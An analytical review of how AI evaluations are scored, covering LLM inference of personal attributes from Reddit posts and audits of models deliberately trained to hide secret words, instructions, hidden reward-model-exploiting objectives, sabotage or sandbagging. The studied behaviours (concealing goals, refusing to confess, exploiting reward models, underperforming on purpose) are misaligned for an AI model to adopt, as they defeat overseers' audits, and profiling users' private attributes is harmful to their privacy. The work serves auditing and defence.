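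Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on tweets from PAN 2018, an author-profiling competition that supplied each writer's gender. GPT-4 correctly inferred the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 writers, or 90.2%. The set had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing at random would score about 50%. GPT-4 did better on PersonalReddit, where its accuracy for sex was 97.8%. Tweets may contain fewer clues. Another likely reason is that PersonalReddit includes only people whose sex a human reader felt able to infer.

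### Synthetic people with known attributes

Inventing the people is one way to get a reliable answer key. For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 300 profiles, which they checked by hand. Language models then played these characters in simulated Reddit discussions and produced 7,823 comments. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains no real person's data, so the team could publish it, whereas the PersonalReddit profiles remain private.

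Forty volunteers tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

SynthPAI also gives a rare measurement of how accurately people can label attributes by reading comments. Their labels matched the profiles' true attributes only 83% of the time. The two labellers of PersonalReddit agreed with each other more often, about 90% of the time, but agreement can overstate accuracy because two readers may draw the same wrong conclusion. The comparison is also rough, since the synthetic characters had instructions not to reveal their attributes explicitly.

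Yukhymenko and colleagues then discarded every label that did not match the profile, which left 1,110. This removed wrong labels from the answer key, but it also left only attributes that a reader, human or machine, had already inferred correctly. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether a model could find something that such a reader would miss.

With the same prompts and scoring as in 2023, GPT-4 got 76% of these labels right, almost ten points lower than on PersonalReddit. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.2% on relationship status and from 78.3% to 69.4% on age, but rose by four or five points each on education and income. The team attributes the overall decline mainly to real users stating facts about themselves outright, which the synthetic characters avoid.

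### Higher scores in 2026

Khan and colleagues applied the 2023 method to SynthPAI with a newer model, GPT-4o, and reported 88.7% success. Much of the gain over GPT-4's 76% two years earlier could come from the scoring. Besides accepting broader places, they tell their grader to judge the best clearly stated alternative when a prediction contains several. They also use a filtered set of 700 labels instead of all 1,110. To find out how much the model itself had improved, someone would have to run both models on the same labels with the same rules.

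GraphProfiler, the paper's own system, scored slightly lower, at 86.7%. It is meant to show which of a user's posts support each guess, so that the user could rewrite or delete those posts.

The team also tested GraphProfiler on real people, using PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories with labels taken from "flair", short tags that users attach to their own names. The team removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex and kept 208 users. GraphProfiler guessed 80.8% of ages and 88.5% of sexes correctly. Flair can be wrong or out of date, but it is a better answer key than a reader's opinion because it doesn't depend on the text the model uses to guess.

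Other recent work also allows three guesses. The prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) asks for the top three guesses in almost the same words as the 2023 prompt. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) allows up to three ranked values for each of 21 attributes. It reports accuracy both for the first value and for any of the three, which shows how much the extra guesses add. It scores the guesses against the survey profile used to generate each synthetic conversation. For a second dataset, which came without participants' profiles, it measures only how many attributes people revealed, not accuracy.

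### Allowing the answer "Unknown"

A model that must always answer will sometimes be right by luck. Evaluators can reduce this by letting it abstain, but in their main tests Khan and colleagues ask for one to three guesses and forbid "Unknown", even if the model has found no evidence.

A separate test of whether a few posts are enough to infer an attribute allows "Unknown" as an answer. GPT-4o is given only the posts that GraphProfiler cited as evidence, or the same number of random posts by the same user. On PANDORA, it was right 51.9% of the time with the cited posts and 7.5% with the random ones. On SynthPAI, the figures were 58.2% and 4.9%.

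PANDORA has as many labels for sex as for age, so a guesser who flipped a coin for sex and got every age wrong would still score about 25%. GPT-4o scored far below that on random posts, presumably because it often answered "Unknown" instead of guessing. This lower baseline makes the gap between the two sets of posts easier to interpret than if the model had been forced to guess.

But if the score only counts correct answers, a wrong guess scores the same as "Unknown", so always guessing gives the highest expected score even when abstaining is allowed. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns one point, "Unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *w* points. With a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns p − w(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than w/(1 + w). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, and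 above 75% if it is three points.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how reliable a system's guesses are when it can abstain. One system might answer all 100 questions and get 60 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 45 right. The first has higher accuracy, at 60% against 45%, but the second is right 90% of the time when it answers, so a stranger could act on its guesses with much more confidence.

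Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, makes a similar point about anonymised tables of personal data. Attackers often target only a fraction of the people in a dataset, such as those with unusual records. He therefore argues that a measure of risk should combine precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, with recall, which reflects how many people the attack reaches. In his experiments, more than a quarter of the attacks posed a risk by his combined measure but looked safe by an earlier one.

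Evaluators also need to distinguish abstentions from technical failures. AutoProfiler, another system that Khan and colleagues tested, finished for only 144 of the 208 PANDORA users, mostly failing on those with very long histories. Its success rate was 57.0% across all users, with missing answers counted as failures, but 82.2% among users for whom all three compared systems gave an answer. The lower figure fairly describes the tool's current overall performance, while the higher one is closer to the accuracy of the guesses it makes.

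*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) reports GPT-5.2's empty answers separately and scores the rest on a graded scale rather than as right or wrong. GPT-5.2 received high scores on 90% of its inferences about users' languages, 67% of those about current residence, and 45% of those about family composition. The paper gives the last figure as 45.45%, which matches 5 out of 11 or 10 out of 22, so the samples may be very small.

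Asking the guesser how sure it is can serve much the same purpose as letting it abstain. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) asks for a certainty rating with each inference, where 5 means the text contains clear evidence. An evaluator with such ratings can drop the least certain guesses and calculate accuracy at several cut-offs, without choosing a penalty for wrong answers in advance. This works only if the ratings are informative, which the evaluator can check by testing whether guesses rated 5 are right more often than the rest.

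## One guess or five: models trained to keep a secret

When evaluators put the hidden information into a model themselves, they know the right answer and don't have to rely on a reader's opinion. Cywiński and colleagues did this to compare methods of finding out what a model conceals. They used three kinds of target model, which hide a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Text-only methods use only the messages sent to the target and its replies. Activation methods read the numbers the target calculates internally as it processes a text. Both kinds produce evidence for a guesser, whose success rate is the method's score. The paper prints the three sets of scores side by side, but the scales and the number of guesses allowed differ between them.

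### Three targets and two sets of prompts

The word-hiding models learned from conversations in which the assistant gives hints but never says the word. The gender models learned from advice that suits only women or only men. The third model receives a new secret instruction, in encoded form, with each request (to answer as a telegram, for example) and has learned to follow it without revealing it. All three kinds of model also learned from examples of refusing to disclose the secret.

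The team used two sets of prompts. *Standard* prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking the word-hiding model for a hint or asking the others an everyday question. The replies may contain clues. *Direct* prompts are demands for the secret. The target usually refuses, and the refusal gives the guesser no clues.

| | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
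| Guesser | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| What the guesser knows in advance | The target has a secret word | The target follows an encoded instruction | The target knows the user's gender |
| Final answer | One word | Five instructions | "Male" or "female" |
| Trials in each prompt set | 1,000 for each of 3 models | 1,600 | 1,000 for each of 2 models |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The guesser is always smaller than the target, because an auditor of the most advanced models may not have an equally capable model to help.

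In each trial, the guesser sees one exchange with the target and the output of the method under test. For gender, some activation methods return 200 items, and the small guessers handled that much evidence poorly, so the team split the harder tasks into stages. To guess the instruction, the guesser proposes words for each position, discards those that only repeat the conversation, and assembles five instructions from the rest.

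A low score can therefore come from a good method and a poor guesser. On standard prompts, one activation method scored 18.5 on the instruction, lower than the 23.7 the guesser scored from the conversation alone. Extra evidence wouldn't hurt an ideal guesser, because it could ignore that evidence. But the final stage allows only words collected earlier, so bad evidence can rule out a guess that the conversation would have suggested.

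### Why the three scores are not comparable

| | Word: % correct | Instruction: mean best grade, 0 to 100 | Gender: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts, conversation only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Standard prompts, best activation method | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct prompts, conversation only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct prompts, best activation method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Direct prompts, best text-only method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

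On direct prompts, a guesser who sees only the conversation has almost no evidence about the secret. The third row therefore shows roughly what blind guessing scores on each scale, which is about 1 for the word, 13 for the instruction and 50 for gender. A score of 50 would be far above chance for the word but no better than chance for gender.

The best activation methods on standard prompts score 85.1 for the word and 85.4 for gender, but gender is easier to guess by chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the word score is still about 85, while the gender score drops to 71. The baseline for gender is 50% because the team tested both a "male" and a "female" model. A guesser that always answered "female" would score 100% on one of them and 0% on the other.

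The instruction score is the hardest to interpret, because very different sets of grades can have the same average. This matters less near the top of the scale. Suppose an auditor finds a guess useful if it earns at least a 7 out of 10, which the grading scale defines as the same core objective with minor variations. An average of 96.8 then requires a useful guess in at least 92% of trials, even if all the others earned a 6.

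Partial credit also lets a guesser score well without evidence. To check that the target had learned its task, Cywiński and colleagues used 20 held-out instructions, many of which ask for nearly the same thing. Four ask for enthusiasm, excitement or energy, and anger, exaggeration, brevity and long-windedness have two instructions each. Five fixed guesses, one for each theme, would be close to correct for 12 of the 20. If the auditing trials used the same or similar instructions, a guesser who knew the usual themes could score far above the small Llama model's 13.4.

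The 1,600 instruction trials cover only 20 secrets, because they combine 20 requests with 20 instructions and take four replies for each pair. The paper gives the 96.8 a margin of ±0.04, which can hardly include the uncertainty from choosing these 20 instructions rather than others.

### How much the best of five gains from noise

Cywiński and colleagues allow five guesses at the encoded instruction because it has several words, and they keep only the highest grade. Even if the five guesses are equally good, that grade is the one the grader happened to give most leniently.

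Suppose that each of *k* guesses deserves the grade *t*, and that the grader adds an independent error to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The highest grade is then *t* plus the largest error. With two guesses, the larger error equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. That average has mean 0, and the distance has mean 2σ/√π, so the highest grade exceeds *t* by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ.

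For larger *k*, the largest error is below zσ only if all *k* errors are, which has probability Φ(z)^k. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging over it gives

gain = σ · ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of *z*. The table shows the result for guesses that deserve 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.1, or one point on the 0 to 10 scale.

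| Guesses | Average gain | Average best grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.485 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.516 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.554 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.651 |

Five guesses that are each worth 0.40 thus score about 0.52, and ten score 0.55. Under this model, the gain keeps growing with each additional guess after that, but slowly.

The best-of-five gain of 1.16σ assumes that the grader's errors are independent and the guesses are equally good. If the grader overrates all five guesses about a particular secret, taking the maximum adds nothing to that shared error. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.82σ. The guesses may also differ in quality. If one should score 0.9 and the others 0.2, the better guess will almost always get the highest score, and the gain from noise is close to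 zero.

In practice, the guesses usually differ in true quality and the grades are also noisy. Suppose true quality varies around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best grade in each set then averages 0.564. The best guess in each set has an average true quality of 0.516, but the guess that the noisy grader picks averages only 0.482. The rise from 0.40 to 0.564 is therefore partly a real benefit of having several guesses and partly noise.

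Cywiński and colleagues ask for five different instructions but encourage the guesser to submit variants that share most of their words. These are likely to be of similar quality, so noise has more effect on which one gets the highest grade. Every method they compare on the instruction gets five guesses, which removes much of the problem from comparisons within that column. Some of it remains, because a method with five mediocre guesses gains more than a method with one excellent guess among its five, and grades near 10 have little room to rise. The guesser also ranks its five instructions by likelihood, so reporting the grade of the first one alongside the maximum would have shown how much the other four added.

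### What the controls rule out

The baseline with only the conversation shows how much the guesser could have worked out from the target's reply. The 4-billion-parameter guesser names the word in 42.1% of standard trials from a single exchange, so an activation method that scored 42% would have contributed nothing beyond the conversation.

A second control tested whether the guesser was using evidence that would be in the activations without the secret training. A model that reads a hint about wedding rings and Olympic medals may well have something like "gold" in its activations even if no one taught it a secret. The team therefore took the same readings from the original model, which had no training on the secret, and gave them to the guesser with the same conversations. The method that had scored 85.1% on the word now scored 29.9%, and the best method for gender fell from 85.4% to 50.0%,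 so the useful evidence had come from what the target learned in training.

The word scores in this control are well below the 42.1% baseline, and one method fell to 8.9%. The guesser's instructions probably explain this. The guesser is told that the words read from the activations often contain the secret itself, and that it should rely on them when in doubt. This is bad advice if the words come from a model with no secret. The 55-point gap between 85.1% and 29.9% therefore exaggerates what the activations add, which is 43 points over the baseline.

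For the instruction, the original model is an imperfect no-secret control, because the encoded text is in the prompt and Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64. With one method, the original model's activations raised the score from 23.7 to 27.4, compared with 48.8 for the trained target. Cywiński and colleagues report this control for activation methods on standard prompts. Their highest instruction score, 96.8, comes from a text-only method on direct prompts. Running that method on the original model would show how much of the score depends on the target having learned to keep a secret.

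Cywiński and colleagues also tuned their methods. For example, they tried ten variants of one text-only method on the gender models, and the variants' success rates on a validation set ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. Picking the best of ten inflates a score for the same reason that picking the best of five grades does. They avoided this by testing the best variant on separate prompts, where it scored 95.5%. But an auditor can only choose a variant this way if they already know some of the answers. An auditor who didn't know any, and happened to pick the weakest variant, would have done no better than chance.

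### Unrelated chat in the training data

Minder and colleagues found that training a model on only one narrow task can leave traces in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. An activation method may therefore find the secret easily because the training was so narrow, and it might do much worse on a model that learned the secret among many other things.

Cywiński and colleagues added unrelated chat to each target's training data, with ten turns of it for every turn that introduces the secret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which reuses these targets, describes the added chat as a way to reduce this concern.

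Secrets trained into a model are still artificial, even with more chat data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* points out that models trained specifically to lie or conceal may not resemble models whose dishonesty arose in other ways. It instead studies Chinese models that often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have the knowledge.

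### Ten prompts and up to fifty candidates

Several of the same researchers had published a smaller study in May 2025. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models to hide a word each, which they drew from a list of 1,000 common nouns. Someone who had the list but no other evidence would guess a word correctly once in a thousand tries. The team put ten prompts to each model and reported three measures:

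- *Pass@10* is the share of models for which at least one of the ten attempts found the word. The authors treat it as their main result.
- *Majority@10* is the share for which the most frequent guess over the ten prompts was right.
- *Accuracy* is the share of correct attempts over all prompts and models.

They also varied how many candidates an activation method could submit per prompt.

| Method | Pass@10 | Majority@10 | Accuracy |
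|---|---|---|---|
| A second model guesses from the hints | 95.0% | 80.0% | 54.5% |
| Best text-only method aimed at the target itself | 70.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Best activation method, 1 candidate | 35.0% | 25.0% | 16.5% |
| Same activation method, 5 candidates | 75.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |

Which method ranks first depends on the measure. The direct text-only method has the highest accuracy, but the second model scores 25 points higher on pass@10. The text-only method found the word for 14 of the 20 targets, and about 82% of its attempts on those were right. It never succeeded on the other six, so more attempts of the same kind would probably have helped little. The second model found 19 of the 20 words, but less reliably.

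These attempts differ from the repeated samples in coding benchmarks. Each comes from a different prompt, and the target always gives its most likely reply. With 20 targets, one more or one fewer success changes pass@10 by five percentage points.

The last row of the table allows five candidates on each of ten prompts. A success may therefore mean that the word was among up to 50 candidates, though many probably repeat. The majority vote reduces this list to one answer without using the answer key, and it was right for only 4 of the 20 models. This is slightly worse than the vote did with one candidate per prompt, perhaps because common but irrelevant words appear in many of the lists of five.

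Cywiński and colleagues defend pass@10 by arguing that a person can often check a short list of candidates. This is plausible for a secret word, since an auditor with the candidates "moon" and "chair" can ask for more hints and see which fits. The argument is less convincing for 50 candidates, and the auditor can't rely on the target to confirm a correct guess, because it has learned not to.

In the later study, the guesser sees the hint and a list of 100 words from the same kind of activation reading, but may give only one answer. On standard prompts the guesser was right 84.0% of the time. The targets and prompts changed between the studies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of allowing only one answer. Still, choosing the right answer from a long list supports a much stronger claim than counting the whole list as the answer.

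### One answer from an Activation Oracle

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer plain questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested such oracles on the secret-keeping targets, using the direct prompts. They asked the oracle one question per trial and scored its one answer. They marked answers about the word and gender right or wrong. For the instruction, GPT-4.1 first shortened the oracle's conversational reply to a phrase, which was then scored on the similarity scale from the earlier study.

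The oracle scored 59% on the instruction, against 52% for the best activation method of Cywiński and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues took the 52% from the earlier paper, where it is the average best grade of five guesses, but the oracle had only one guess. If the five guesses had been equally good and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, a single guess would have averaged about 40%, and the oracle would have led by about 18 points instead of 7.

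Other differences favour the oracle. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, while the guesser behind the baseline has 8 billion parameters. The earlier team chose that guesser because it cannot read Base64. The larger model can partly read it, and it receives the activations for the whole prompt, including the encoded text. The oracle might therefore recover that text from the activations and decode it without learning anything about the secret that the target keeps. Karvonen and colleagues compare their oracle with an untrained one, which tests whether the oracle's training helps. Testing the oracle on a target that never learned to keep the instruction secret would help show whether it is only decoding the prompt.

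The oracle scored 21% on the word, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method and 7% for the best text-only method. Karvonen and colleagues describe this set as 20 models, but the earlier scores average only three models, so the figures may cover different words. The score also depends on which activations the oracle receives. A version with a narrower training set got 4.4% of the words right when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given them from a single well-chosen position. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor without an answer key would struggle to choose that position.

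The paper uses ten samples in a separate test on models trained to give bad advice. The oracle describes the activations ten times, and a GPT-5 agent reads all ten descriptions, questions the models and submits one hypothesis, which a grader scores from 1 to 5. The descriptions are evidence for the agent, which still gets only one guess. Both the oracle and the earlier method averaged about 2. This is close to the highest achievable average, because most of these models didn't show the broader misbehaviour required for a score of 3 or more.

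In another test, the number of guesses is less visible. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite sport, and asked the oracle about them. An answer counts as correct if the true value appears anywhere in it. An oracle that listed six sports would therefore get six guesses, but the score would not show this. The open-weight oracles got only about 14% right, so they can't have gained much from extra guesses, but the rule would be risky to use with a guesser trained to score well on the test.

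### Choosing a result with the answer in hand

Two papers from 2026 reuse the word-hiding models but allow very different numbers of guesses. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) asks a small model, gpt-5-nano, for a single word. The guess is based on one activation, recorded when one of 20 target models is about to answer a request for a hint. A target has to use its secret word to give a hint but can refuse a direct demand for the word without using it, so the results shouldn't be compared with the oracle's 21%.

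*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorts the activations of 21 targets into regions and lists the words most closely associated with each region. For 17 targets, the secret is among the top four words of the region displayed. But the authors picked each region by looking for the secret, as they acknowledge, so the real number of guesses is four for every region they could have picked. They also tried a rule that selects two regions without using the secret, which allows up to eight guesses. This rule found the secret for 13 targets.

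## Many investigations, one answer: audits for a hidden objective

A hidden objective is harder to identify than a secret word, which can be named in a single guess, because an auditor sees only the behaviour the objective produces and may describe many behaviours without finding their common cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four human teams investigate, three of which found the objective.

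Four results are too few to show how often such audits succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with any chance from 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an automated auditor that can repeat the investigation as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

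### What counts as finding the objective

The objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that it learns to write what people like. These scores have flaws that the model can learn to exploit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) audits the same target again and describes how its trainers planted the objective. The target first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for recipes that include chocolate and one against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

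The main score counts only reports that identify the root cause, so an auditor who reports only that the model puts chocolate in recipes doesn't score, even though the observation is true. In the 2026 audit, a report must establish that the target knows of these biases as a documented phenomenon. The auditor can establish this by naming the invented paper, finding the training documents, or finding places where the target's activations label its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 grades every report against a fixed rubric.

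This rubric extends the one from Anthropic's 2025 study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier rubric gave too little credit to reports that reached the root cause through activations rather than training data, so the original 13% may be somewhat too low. To calibrate the new grader, two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. This is a sensible way to write a rubric, but agreement on the reports used to tune it doesn't show how often the grader errs on new ones.

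A tool can appear useful when an evaluation scores root causes but not when it scores symptoms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents a tool that translates the target's activations into plain text. In most of the set-ups tested, these agents found the root cause more often than agents without the tool, but they did not find significantly more of the individual quirks.

### Why single investigations fail

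The agent chats with the target, searches its training data, examines its activations and writes a report. A run takes three to eight hours, according to Boyer (2025), whose reading-group notes share the title of Anthropic's post, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic emphasises that the agent sticks to an early hypothesis. It also loses track of its own work over a long investigation. Boyer adds that the agent often doesn't read past the first page of a tool's results, and that it was hard to get it to use its tools at all.

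The 13% success rate applies to what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Boyer reports that the agent identified the root cause in 44% of runs at best, and did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on all three sets of training data. So the choice of tools and data may matter about as much as pooling does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that auditors can do worse with more data when they varied which training data their agents could search. The invented paper was in the pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns. Agents that could search only this text often found the paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, apparently because they assumed that misbehaviour starts in that later data and spent their time searching it.

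According to Boyer, the pooling agent starts with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier runs. Pooling is a natural remedy for fixation because the ten earlier agents may have fixated on different ideas, and a new agent may be less likely to stick with a bad idea than the agent that came up with it. In an informal test, *How good a detective is an AI?*, Claude Fable 5 retrieved a correct name in both uninterrupted runs and then replaced it with its own guess. In a third run, it had to restart from its notes and kept the correct name. Three runs are very weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

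### Three different success rates

Ten investigations followed by one pooled answer produce three success rates, which are easy to mix up.

| Success rate | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run rate | How often one investigation finds the root cause | 13% (reported) |
| At-least-one rate | How often ten investigations include a correct report | 75% (calculated, if runs are independent) |
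| Submitted-answer rate | How often the one pooled answer is correct | 42% (reported) |

The at-least-one rate is the same as pass@10, here 1 − 0.87^10, or 75%. Three of the four human teams also succeeded, but the match is a coincidence. Members of each team could share their findings, so a team's result is more comparable to the pooled agent's 42% than to either of the other two rates.

The submitted-answer rate is lower than the at-least-one rate because someone has to pick the correct report out of the pile. On average, ten reports contain 1.3 correct ones. Under the same assumption of independence, the full breakdown is:

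| Correct reports among ten | How often this happens |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three or more | 13% |

The most common case is one correct report and nine wrong ones, all written by the same model and probably in a similarly confident tone. Picking a report at random would bring the success rate back to 13%. If the pooling agent can be right only when at least one of its ten reports is right, its 42% success rate means that it picks the right explanation in 56% of the batches that contain one. That is much better than the 17% a random pick would achieve in those batches, but the agent still misses the right explanation in nearly half of them.

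The pooled answer can also be right when every report is wrong. One investigator might notice the chocolate, another the missing advice about doctors, and a third might find a document about reward models without seeing why it matters. An agent that reads all three reports could work out the root cause. So 75% isn't a strict upper limit for pooling, and the reported 42% may include some answers that no single run reached.

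### When wrong reports agree

The simplest way to pool reports is to take a vote, which works well if the wrong answers are all different. Suppose each run has a 13% chance of giving the correct explanation and no two wrong runs agree. Two or more correct reports then always win. If only one of the ten reports is correct, all ten tie, and a random draw picks the correct one 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, the vote is right 42% of the time. This happens to match Anthropic's figure, but nothing suggests that its agent simply counts votes.

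The result changes if many of the wrong runs agree. Suppose 40% of runs give the same mistaken explanation, such as a fault in the later training data, and the other wrong answers still all differ. The correct explanation gets more votes than this mistaken one in only 7% of batches and ties with it in another 8%. Even if a coin toss settles the ties, the vote is right at most 11% of the time, less often than a single run. The at-least-one rate doesn't show this difference, because it is 75% in both examples.

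A pooling agent that reads the evidence can do better than a vote, for example by noticing that one report cites a training document while six offer only a theory. How well this works depends on what the reports contain. *DeepFact* (2026) tested something similar with agents that check factual claims. Each agent reached its own verdicts, then compared them with another agent's and decided again. In every pairing, the revised verdicts were more accurate than those of the agent under review. It made little difference whether the stronger agent reviewed the weaker one or the other way round, which the paper takes as a sign that the available evidence limited accuracy more than the agents' skill in judging it did.

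This is encouraging for pooling, but an audit is harder. When two agents disagree about whether a claim is true or false, one of them must be right, but ten audit reports can disagree with one another and all be wrong. If all ten agents searched the same part of the training data, even an excellent judge has no better report to choose.

### Why ten runs may be worth fewer than ten

The 75% figure rests on the assumption that runs succeed or fail independently. This is reasonable for repeated runs with the same target and set-up, as long as the agents don't communicate. Their shared habit of looking in the wrong place doesn't make the runs dependent, because its effect is already included in the 13%.

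The assumption fails when an auditor applies the 13% to a new model, because models can vary in difficulty just as coding problems do. If the agent has a 26% chance per run on half of all models and no chance on the other half, the average is still 13%, but ten runs find the answer for only 48% of models. If the first nine runs on a model have failed, it is probably one on which the agent has no chance, and the probability that the tenth run succeeds is below 2%.

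Anthropic's other results suggest that difficulty does cluster like this. Its evaluation agent, which builds tests for behaviours that researchers describe, succeeded in 88% of runs, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. In another experiment, described by Boyer, the investigator ran 50 times on each of ten models with different planted behaviours. It failed to identify two of the behaviours: writing code that only passes specific tests and deliberately underperforming on research. More runs of the same kind would probably not help much with these two.

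The same objective can be harder to find in another model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted it in Llama 3.3 70B. In the original model, Marks and colleagues had used two techniques for sampling text outside the assistant's usual role, which revealed the reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At these rates, 100 samples with the weaker technique or ten with the stronger one would have a 70% chance of including a revealing one. After the new model was trained to resist such questioning, both rates were close to zero, so an auditor who relied on the earlier rates would badly overestimate the chance of finding the biases in 100 samples.

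The rates may also be lower on other targets, because Anthropic developed its investigator on the same target that it used for the final test. It took precautions against tailoring the investigator to that target, but acknowledges that the results may not be representative.

### Checking every candidate or acting on one

If people can check every report, the at-least-one rate is the more useful of the two ten-run figures. They may spend some time ruling out nine wrong explanations, but a correct tenth is still a discovery. Another of Anthropic's agents works roughly this way. It holds hundreds of conversations with a target, looking for anything worrying, and it uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Boyer reports that it makes two attempts at each of 255 starting ideas, and a filter then keeps the 60 most concerning conversations, which someone still has to read.

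A report is easiest to check when it names something specific. The invented Oxford paper is in the target's training data, so a developer who sees it named in a report can search for it. An outside auditor without the data has to rely on less direct evidence. The tool that translates activations into text sometimes makes up details, so a report based on it alone may name a convincing paper that isn't in the training data.

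Imperfect checks also become less useful as the number of explanations grows. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. Given one correct explanation and nine wrong ones, the reviewer accepts an average of 0.9 correct explanations and 0.9 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted explanations are wrong.

The problem is worse if the model has no hidden objective. If each run on such a model has a 10% chance of producing a false accusation, ten runs will produce at least one 65% of the time. The 13% and 42% figures come only from audits of models that had a hidden objective, so they don't measure how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

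Tests with a mix of models can measure this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two benign ones. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time. But the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors could not reliably identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. Human reviewers therefore may not recognise a correct candidate.

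The submitted-answer rate matters more when someone has to act on a single diagnosis. A developer who wrongly blames the later training data may spend weeks retraining on a cleaned-up version of that data, while the documents that caused the fault remain in the pretraining data. A correct report doesn't help this developer if the pooling agent rejected it.

Evaluators who pool runs could report both rates by grading the individual reports as well as the final answer. Suppose 70 of 100 batches contain a correct report, and the pooled answer is right in 38 of those and in 4 of the remaining 30. The submitted-answer rate is 42%, but in 32 batches the agent had a correct report and failed to choose it. Better selection could recover those cases. The 26 batches with neither a correct report nor a correct answer need better investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues average separate runs in AuditBench,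 which measures the investigations but doesn't test this final choice.

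## Ten guesses at a planted behaviour: AuditBench

An audit of a single target can't show whether a tool would also help with other hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools across many targets. An automated investigator examines a target, submits up to ten predictions, and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with its best set of tools and in 35.5% when it could only chat with the target. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how many of the planted behaviours someone could have guessed without examining the targets.

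### The targets and the runs

All 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the target to hide it.

"Transcript" targets learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document" targets learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that, at this stage, the document targets confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript targets on about 9%. The team therefore trained all the targets not to confess. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gave the target cleaned-up replies to imitate. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used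 the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced more secretive targets.

The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target, keeps a log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. At the end, it must cut these to ten at most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the list. The team tested 13 sets of tools, which were chat alone and chat plus each of 12 additions.

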